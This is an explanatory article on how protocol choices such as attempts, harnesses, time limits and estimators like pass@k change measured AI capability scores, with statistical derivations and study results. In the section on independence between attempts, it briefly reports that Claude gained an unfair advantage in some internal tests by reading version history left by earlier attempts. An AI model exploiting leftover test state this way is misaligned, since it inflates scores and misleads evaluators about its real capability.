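# How evaluation protocol choices change measured AI capability estimates

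## What a capability score estimates

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, software bugs to repair or flights to book, grades the results and usually reports the percentage of tasks that the model got right. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and companies use them to choose between products. The percentage depends on both the model and the rules of the test, such as how many tries the model gets, how long each try may last, what the grader accepts and what happens to a run that crashes. Two competent evaluators with different rules can get very different percentages from the same model.

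Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a percentage score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and that anyone who treats it as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what being capable means. That theory is usually classical test theory, an early 20th-century theory of tests given to people. It treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error, and assumes the errors average out to zero.

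### Tasks, attempts and the protocol

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. An attempt, or run, is one independent try at a task by a model, started from a clean state. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that fixes a bug on one attempt may fail on the next. A model's success probability on a task is the chance that one attempt succeeds under fixed rules. This probability varies from task to task (Anthropic's example is 90% on one and 50% on another), and a model's capability distribution is the spread of its success probabilities over the tasks of interest.

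Randomness can noticeably change a score from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. They ran each configuration of model and software ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes a model always pick the most likely next word, did not remove the variation.

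The rules of the test form its protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, counts every operational procedure in an evaluation as part of it. In practice a protocol fixes:

- the tasks in the suite, and any that the evaluator leaves out;
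- the prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning that the model may do;
- the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its actions;
- the provider whose servers run the model, since some providers cut answers short;
- the number of attempts at each task, and the budget, meaning the limit on time, money, actions or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes);
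- the scoring rule;
- the treatment of invalid runs, such as those in which the connection to the model fails;
- the way in which the evaluator combines attempts and tasks into one number.

According to a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, changing only the harness moved the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Prompt and temperature mattered much less in Epoch AI's own trial on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One model's average ranged from 74% to 80% across the settings, and with so few questions that range could be chance.

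The way an evaluation handles invalid runs can also change a score. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if the request still failed, so a provider with overloaded servers got a lower score for the same model. For its public results, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, instead limits its repeated-run measures to cases with a gradeable answer on every attempt.

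Jo and Wilson object that evaluators treat the effects of such choices as noise when they are systematic. In their extension of the classical model, the score on item $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the underlying capability on that item, $s(x_i)$ the effect of the wording, $r(h)$ the effect of settings such as temperature, $g(c)$ the effect of context such as the system prompt, and $\epsilon_i$ the random error. Repeating the test under one protocol averages out $\epsilon_i$ and leaves the other terms where they were. If a poor harness costs a model ten points, a hundred repetitions will give a very precise estimate of the lower figure. A success probability therefore has no definite value until somebody has named the protocol.

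### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models each attempt 100 tasks once under the same protocol. Model A has a success probability of 0.5 on every task, while Model B has a success probability of 1 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half. Both will score about 50%.

If the evaluator draws the tasks at random from a large pool, each result is equally likely to be a pass or a failure for either model. Model A has an even chance of passing whichever task is drawn, while model B's result depends on whether the task is one of the half it can solve. The two lists of passes and failures follow exactly the same probabilities, so no statistical method can tell the models apart from these results.

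A second attempt at each task is enough to distinguish A from B, since A passes both attempts on about a quarter of the tasks and B on half. With five attempts, the gap is very wide. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a task with success probability $p$, these are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$ respectively, and a suite's score is the average over its tasks.

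| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969 | 0.5 |
| pass^5 | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Share of tasks with mixed results in five attempts | 0.938 | 0 |

The last row follows a classification in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, those it solves on only some runs, and those it solves on none.

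An evaluator who averages over the tasks before applying the formula, rather than after, gets 0.969 for both models, which is right for A but nearly double the true value for B. Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes all three attempts with probability 0.75³, about 42%. That calculation holds for a single task or for an agent like A, but an agent like B with an average of 75% would pass all three attempts on 75% of the tasks. It would also pass all ten attempts on 75% of the tasks, whereas the guide describes pass@k as approaching 100% and pass^k as falling to 0% by ten attempts.

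Real models lie somewhere between A and B. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness. Its pass@1, the average over single attempts, was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, like A, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. If it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, like B, both would have been 34.4%. Devstral-2, in a different harness, was closer to B, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

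*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, reports a similar pair. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two question sets, one of word problems about small tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions. The table problems therefore had more of B's pattern, and the logic problems more of A's.

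### Estimand, estimator, bias and variance

An estimand is the quantity that the evaluator wants to know. Average success probability, pass@5 and pass^5 are different estimands, and models A and B tie only on the first. The estimand also depends on which tasks the evaluator cares about. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. One attempt at each of 100 tasks is enough to determine model B's benchmark accuracy, because B would pass and fail the same tasks on a repeat. Its generalized accuracy stays uncertain, since another 100 tasks might include 45 that it can do, or 55.

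An estimator is a rule for turning results into a guess at the estimand. Over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimator's bias is the difference between its average guess and the estimand, and its variance measures how widely its guesses scatter around that average.

Running each task only a few times can bias a measure of consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, observe that accuracy alone cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They propose running each task $K$ times, taking the observed success rate $\hat{p}$ on each, and averaging $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks. If the true probabilities were used in place of $\hat{p}$, A, which has a 50% chance of passing each task, would score 0, and B, which always passes some tasks and always fails the rest,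 would score 1. With five attempts per task, however, A often gets uneven results by chance, such as four passes out of five, and its measured consistency averages 0.2. The bias for A is $1/K$, so adding attempts per task reduces it but adding tasks does not.

For variance the useful tool is a decomposition that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out. He writes the score on a question as the model's mean on that question plus noise. If $x$ stands for the means and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of the noise on question $i$, then the variance of the average score over $n$ questions is

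$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}.$$

For both A and B the numerator is 0.25, so on 100 tasks the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 5 percentage points. A's 0.25 comes entirely from noise within tasks, so averaging five attempts per task divides it by five and cuts A's standard error to 2.2 points. B's standard error stays at 5 points because its 0.25 comes entirely from differences between tasks. In an intermediate case that Miller works out, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per task reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. More attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more tasks.

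### Independence between attempts

The powers in the table above rest on the assumption that, for a given task and protocol, the result of one attempt does not change the chances of the next. Anthropic's guide describes how this fails in practice. If several attempts run in an environment with too little memory, they may all fail for that reason, and the results will look like model B's regardless of the model. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Later attempts then have better odds than the first, and pass@5 rises although the model has not changed. The remedy is to start every attempt from a clean environment.

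Even with clean environments, attempts at the same task share that task's difficulty, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks are not 500 independent observations. Miller warns against calculating a standard error by pooling all the answers. For model B, pooling would give a standard error of 2.2 points, but the uncertainty about the wider set of tasks is still 5 points.

### Runs that the evaluator stops

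Time limits create a different problem, because the evaluator cannot wait forever. Suppose a model would eventually finish every run, with completion times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours. (Under this distribution, an unfinished run's chance of finishing in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted.) If the evaluator stops every run at 5 hours, about 393 out of 1,000 runs finish.

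Each of the 607 runs is a right-censored observation, meaning the evaluator knows that it would have taken more than 5 hours but not how much more. If the evaluator deletes those runs and keeps no count of them, the remaining 393 are truncated data, which contain no record of the long runs.

Averaging only the finished runs gives 2.3 hours, and counting each stopped run as 5 hours gives 3.9. Both estimators are badly biased, and even a million runs would not fix that. In this case, dividing the total running time of all runs, finished and stopped (about 3,935 hours), by the number of completions corrects the bias and gives 10 hours.

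That recipe comes from the likelihood, which is the probability of the data (or the probability density, for exact times) as a function of the unknown mean $m$. The best estimate is the $m$ that maximizes it. A run that finished at time $t$ contributes the density at that time, $\frac{1}{m}e^{-t/m}$. A run that the evaluator stopped at 5 hours contributes the probability of lasting longer than that, $e^{-5/m}$. With $d$ completions and total running time $T$, the product of all the contributions is $m^{-d}e^{-T/m}$, which peaks at $m = T/d$.

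In truncated data, a finished run contributes to the likelihood its density divided by the probability of finishing within 5 hours, because only runs that finished by then could have entered the file. An evaluator who knows the cutoff can in principle still recover the mean this way, but the estimate is fragile. If the true mean were 20 hours instead of 10, the average of the finished runs would rise only from 2.3 hours to 2.4. The share of runs that finish would fall from 39% to 22%, but the evaluator can't calculate that share because truncation leaves no record of the unfinished runs.

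Dividing total time by completions works only because the times are exponential. Kaplan–Meier estimation handles stopped runs without assuming a particular distribution. Both methods require a stopping rule that doesn't depend on how a run is going, so an evaluator who cuts off runs that look hopeless will underestimate completion times with either method.

### Different users, different estimands

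No protocol suits every purpose, because people want to know different things about a model. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can ask for five versions of a patch and keep whichever one passes. Pass@5 measures performance in that situation, where model A is by far the better tool. A customer who asks an airline's agent to change a booking gets one attempt and may have no way to check it. A and B are equally good for a single request. A company that handles the same kinds of request every day would probably prefer B, since its staff can learn which half of the requests not to give it.

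A risk assessor may want to know whether an attacker with time and money could get a model to do something dangerous even once. One attempt on a small budget with a generic prompt could badly understate what the model can do. The International Network accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find out what each can do, and it recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. The worst case also matters for accidents. Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety measures out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

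## One success in several attempts: HumanEval and pass@k

Pass@k became a standard measure through HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. (The coding agent that OpenAI launched as Codex in May 2025 is a different product.) Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then check whether the model's code behaves as described. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. According to a Princeton University lecture, however, solutions to some common exercises, such as testing whether a number is prime, may have been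 in the training data anyway.

With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval. With ten attempts it solved 46.8%, and with a hundred 72.3% (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). GPT-3, without the extra training on code, solved none with one attempt. These scores are outdated, but the formula used to calculate them is still in use, for instance in *CodeForge-MA* (October 2026), a paper on code-writing models.

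The best sampling temperature also depended on $k$. For one of the smaller Codex models, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to pass.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to make 100 attempts at each problem and record whether any succeeded. This throws away information, because a problem with one success counts the same as a problem with sixty. Chen and colleagues instead made $n = 200$ attempts at each problem, counted the successes $c$, and estimated pass@k for every $k$ up to 100 with

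$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ recorded attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of these picks contain only failures, so the formula gives the share of picks with at least one success. Each pick is a set of $k$ independent attempts, so its chance of containing a success is pass@k by definition. The share given by the formula therefore equals pass@k on average.

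The algebra confirms it. Let $p$ be the success probability and $q = 1-p$ the chance of failure. A count of $c$ successes has probability $\binom{n}{c}p^c q^{n-c}$, and multiplying this by the share of all-failure picks gives

$$\binom{n}{c}p^c q^{n-c}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = q^k\cdot\binom{n-k}{c}p^c q^{n-k-c}.$$

The right-hand side is $q^k$ times the probability of $c$ successes in $n-k$ attempts. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all possible values of $c$, so the expected share of all-failure picks is $q^k$, and the formula's expected value is $1-(1-p)^k$.

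The method needs $n$ to be at least $k$ because it involves choosing $k$ of the $n$ attempts. Any estimator that is unbiased for every $p$ has the same requirement. The average value of any estimate from $n$ attempts is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, but $1-(1-p)^k$ has degree $k$, so the two cannot be equal for every $p$ when $n$ is less than $k$.

The formula allows $n$ to be only slightly above $k$, but the estimate is then noisy. At $n = k$, each problem again scores either 0 or 1. Even with Chen and colleagues' 200 attempts per problem, a single success gives a problem a score of 0.5 at $k = 100$, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can greatly change a hard problem's score.

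### One curve, two opposite errors

The plug-in estimate, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, is a shortcut that uses the observed success rate in place of the true probability. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (Lee, 2025) gives an example with ten attempts and three successes. For pass@5, the unbiased estimate is $1 - 21/252 = 0.917$, and the plug-in estimate is $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.832$.

These two numbers alone don't show which method is better, because bias depends on the average estimate over all possible success counts. If the true success probability is 0.3, the correct pass@5 is 0.832, so the plug-in estimate happens to be exactly right when three of the ten attempts succeed. But another ten attempts might produce one success or five.

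| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance, if p = 0.3 | Plug-in pass@5 | Unbiased pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 or more | 0.150 | 0.969 to 1 | 0.996 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.760 | 0.832 |

The plug-in estimate is about seven points too low on average. The cause is the shape of the curve. The chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, is a convex function of $p$: it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. An observed rate that is too low by 0.1 therefore adds more to the estimated chance of failure than a rate that is too high by 0.1 takes away. The errors in the observed rate average out to zero, but their effects on pass@k don't. For large $n$ the shortfall is roughly

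$$\frac{k(k-1)\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}}{2n},$$

so it shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

This matters for comparisons because evaluators make different numbers of attempts. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the model StarCoder used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models behind an API. If a problem has a 5% success probability, its true pass@10 is 40%. The plug-in estimate would average about 34% with 20 attempts and 39% with 200, so an open model would appear about six points better than an equally good API model.

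The same curve causes the opposite error, seen with model B in the previous section, when an evaluator averages the success rates before applying the formula. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which Codex's success probabilities are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Its pass@10 scores on them are nearly 1, 0.845 and 0.049, which average 0.63. Applying the formula to the average success probability, 0.358, gives 0.99 instead. This calculation treats the three problems as one problem of medium difficulty, but extra attempts add little on the easy problem, which Codex usually solves in one attempt, or on the very hard one.

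Across all of HumanEval, the formula predicts a pass@10 of 97% from Codex's pass@1 of 28.8%, but the measured pass@10 is 46.8%. The different temperatures used for different $k$ could explain some of this 50-point gap, but nowhere near all of it.

More attempts correct the shortfall on a single task but not the overestimate on a mixed set, because the tasks really do differ. Chen and colleagues avoid the overestimate by applying their formula to each problem before averaging.

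### A different k, a different winner

The ranking of two models can change with $k$, because pass@k depends on how each model's successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while a second has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first leads by 60% to 30% at $k = 1$ and by 60% to 51% at $k = 2$, but the second leads by 66% to 60% at $k = 3$. In Chen and colleagues' results, the code-completion product Tabnine scored higher than the smallest Codex model on pass@1 (2.6% against 2.0%) but lower on pass@100 (7.6% against 8.6%), though one percentage point on HumanEval is fewer than two problems.

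In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) based a much larger claim on such a reversal. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers often use to train reasoning models. The model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the successful kinds of response more likely. They asked whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. To find out, they compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after the training, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and the same prompt, temperature and token limit for both versions.

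At $k = 1$, the trained models scored well above the "base" models, which had not had this training. As $k$ grew, the base models caught up, and in most comparisons they overtook the trained ones. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. The table shows results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as its training went on. The Omni-MATH columns cover 821 problems that the team kept out of the training.

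| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By the end of training, pass@1 on Omni-MATH had nearly tripled, while pass@256 had fallen by 5 points, or about 43 problems. On Minerva, Yue and colleagues found that training produced more problems with success rates near 1 and more with a rate of 0, which moves a model towards model B's pattern. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but it still fell behind at large $k$, so less varied answers don't fully explain the gap.

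The reversal is less universal than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. When they trained the same model with six different algorithms, all six versions beat the base model on MATH500 at $k = 256$, by between 0.2 and 1.2 points, and three of the six were slightly ahead on Omni-MATH. Pass@1 may also somewhat overstate the gain from training. They deliberately gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and without examples base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This lowers their scores a lot at $k = 1$ but very little at $k = 256$.

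Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what this kind of training can achieve. The lists of solved problems fit that conclusion fairly well. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model never solved. But a model that fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts may still have a small chance of solving it, so "solvable" here means solvable within that many attempts.

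### Lucky guesses

In the main reply to Yue and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, and that a large $k$ gives them many chances to do so. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct. On this measure, with another language model judging the reasoning, the trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model beat its base version at every $k$ up to 1,024.

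They also argue theoretically that if correct reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding answers alone will still reinforce correct reasoning on average. The argument is sound, but it applies only if the model already produces some correct reasoning to reinforce. It doesn't show that training can produce solutions the base model would never have found, which is the point in dispute.

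Guessing is a legitimate concern in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random on each attempt would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, and their guesses may well be more accurate.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were reaching correct answers by luck. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the pass@k curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that the base models'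 successes were mostly luck.

Programming problems are better than mathematics problems for settling this question, because a program is very unlikely to pass a good set of unit tests by chance. The evidence from programming conflicts. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in code as in mathematics, but Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a recent set of programming problems. The safest conclusion is that this kind of reinforcement learning often, but not inevitably, narrows the range of problems a model can solve in a few hundred attempts.

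### A Bayesian alternative

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue against using pass@k to rank models because the metric is noisy, particularly when $k$ is close to the number of attempts, and has no simple formula for its uncertainty. They propose using Bayesian statistics to estimate the average success probability instead.

A Bayesian estimate begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about an unknown quantity before seeing any data. The evaluator then updates it with the data to get a posterior, which describes what to believe afterwards. Hariri and colleagues sort each attempt into one of several categories, such as wrong, partly correct and correct, and use a Dirichlet distribution as the prior over the category probabilities. A Dirichlet prior is easy to update because the evaluator only adds the observed count in each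 category to a starting count. The uniform prior, under which every combination of probabilities is equally likely, has a starting count of 1 in each category.

For plain pass or fail, $c$ successes in $N$ attempts give a posterior mean of $(c+1)/(N+2)$, so three successes in ten give 0.33 rather than 0.30. The posterior also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Here the 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.61, so pass@5 on this task could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.99. That range is much wider than the gap between 0.832 and 0.917 in Lee's example, although averaging over many tasks reduces the uncertainty without reducing the bias.

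Averaging the posterior means over $M$ questions gives

$$\mu = \frac{1 + Na}{N+2},$$

where $a$ is the ordinary average accuracy. Every model with the same number of attempts gets the same formula, and $\mu$ always rises with $a$, so the Bayesian ranking is identical to the ranking by average accuracy. The values themselves can differ a lot. With one attempt per question, a model that gets 90% right has a $\mu$ of only 63%, because the prior pulls everything towards one half.

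What the method adds is a measure of uncertainty. If $m_i$ is the posterior mean on question $i$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the overall estimate is given by

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M^2(N+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i(1-m_i).$$

Hariri and colleagues compare two models by dividing the difference between the models' scores by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}$. A result of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the ranking is correct, and below that they treat the models as tied. Even with only 30 questions, $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero as the attempts per question increase, so it measures uncertainty only about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the accuracy on those particular questions.

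They tested the method on four sets of competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025 (from Harvard and MIT) and BrUMO 2025 (from Brown University). Each model attempted every question 80 times, and the reference ranking ordered models by their average accuracy over all 80 attempts. With eleven models, the Bayesian ranking converged to the reference order after an average of 44 attempts on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. The paper contradicts itself on AIME 2025, where a figure caption reports that the ranking converged but the text says it did not within 80 attempts. With 20 models and ties allowed, AIME 2025 supported only 11 distinct ranks.

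This test favours the Bayesian method by design. The reference is average accuracy, and an estimate of average accuracy from a few attempts will approach it faster than an estimate of pass@8 will. The prior does not contribute to this speed, since the Bayesian ranking and the average-accuracy ranking are the same. In Yue and colleagues' study, pass@1 and pass@256 put different models first, so a method that converges quickly on the pass@1 order gives the wrong order for 256 attempts.

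Bayesian estimation can also be used with pass@k. The same posterior for three successes in ten gives an expected pass@5 of 0.82. But with no successes in ten attempts, the uniform prior still gives an expected pass@5 of 0.31, which would badly inflate the score of a model that can't do most of the tasks. Hariri and colleagues allow for priors based on earlier results, such as those of an older version of the model. In their simulations, a prior worth one to four attempts per question improved the ranking when new data were scarce, while one worth eight or sixteen made it worse once more data had come in.

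### When a checker exists

Anyone who relies on pass@k must be able to recognise a success among the attempts, like the programmer in the previous section who tests five versions of a patch. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the unit tests to pick a correct one. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A programmer who had to select by probability because they had no tests would have gained about a sixth of the improvement measured by pass@100.

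An imperfect checker can recover much of the gain from repeated attempts. On the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, Codex solved 4.1% with one attempt and 25.0% with a thousand. Each problem comes with three public examples of correct input and output. When Chen and colleagues discarded the attempts that failed those examples and submitted one of the rest, Codex solved 22.8%.

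A checker that accepts wrong answers raises pass@k in the same way as lucky guessing. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) warns that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the unit tests. If a problem's tests accept a faulty program on 1% of attempts, a model that never writes a correct program will have a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63% on that problem.

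## Thousands of attempts: repeated sampling and its power laws

HumanEval made pass@k familiar at up to 100 attempts per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) went up to 10,000. They used 128 random problems each from GSM8K and MATH (harder competition problems), 130 from MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs in the language Lean) and 140 from CodeContests (competitive programming). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, they made only 250 attempts per bug to save money.

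The models were Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and a DeepSeek coding model. All are weak by current standards, but researchers still use the data to test forecasting methods. Brown and colleagues call the share of problems that a model solves at least once "coverage". This is the same as pass@k, and they estimated it with Chen and colleagues' formula.

| Model and task set | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
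|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best single-attempt score on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, so repeated attempts let a weaker model beat the leading system. But the eight Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

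Proof checkers can identify correct attempts in Lean, and unit tests can in code, but a user with a new mathematics problem has no answer key. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting, with a second model that scores them, and with a combination of the two. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the most that any of the three selection methods improved was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears in only a few of thousands of attempts.

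Faults in the checker also matter more at this scale. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed one GSM8K problem 10,000 times because the answer key was wrong. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one supposedly correct solution. In SWE-bench Lite, 34 bugs had unreliable tests that could pass a faulty patch by chance. For those bugs, Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on each patch and took the majority result.

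### Exponential on each task, a power law over the set

Brown and colleagues found that they could often describe coverage $c$ after $k$ attempts by

$$-\ln c \approx A k^{-r},$$

where $A$ and $r$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the task set. This is a power law: multiplying the number of attempts by ten always multiplies $-\ln c$ by the same factor. When coverage is high, $-\ln c$ is almost the same as the failure rate, the share of tasks still unsolved. At 95% coverage, for example, it is 0.051.

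Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$, much faster than any power law. In Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models, they found exponential decline on each of the 128 MATH problems, but a power law for the average across them.

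Progress slows because the tasks differ in difficulty. Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so the remaining failures come increasingly from hard ones.

To derive the power law, suppose that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The parameter $a$ controls the low end. When $a$ is below 1, the density grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the set contains many nearly impossible tasks. The expected failure rate after $k$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^k$ over this distribution:

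$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b+k-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}.$$

Each factor in the product form, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also uses, is the chance that a model will fail a task again after failing it $i$ times. The chance that it succeeds on the next attempt is therefore $a/(a+b+i)$, which is close to $a/i$ once $i$ is large. Each failure lowers this chance because it is evidence that the task is hard.

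The logarithm of the product falls by roughly $a/i$ at step $i$. Over $k$ attempts, these terms add up to about $a\ln k$, so the failure rate is proportional to $e^{-a\ln k} = k^{-a}$. For large $k$, the exact constant of proportionality is $\Gamma(a+b)/\Gamma(b)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

With $a = 0.3$, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the failure rate ($10^{-0.3} \approx 0.50$). The table compares a single task with a success probability of 0.1 to a set of tasks whose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.3, 2.7) distribution, which also has a mean of 0.1.

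| Attempts | Failure rate, one task with p = 0.1 | Failure rate, Beta(0.3, 2.7) set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.08 |

This value of $a$ is realistic. For the Pythia models on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents ranging from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. The fits are decent but not exact. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve gives 61% coverage at 10,000 attempts (57% measured) and 0.14% at one attempt (0.27% measured).

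The result extends beyond the Beta distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution whose density behaves like $p^{a-1}$ near zero produces a failure rate proportional to $k^{-a}$ for large $k$, and that, under mild conditions, only such distributions produce a power law. The exponent therefore depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the model. If an evaluator removed every task with a success probability below some minimum, the failure rate would eventually fall exponentially.

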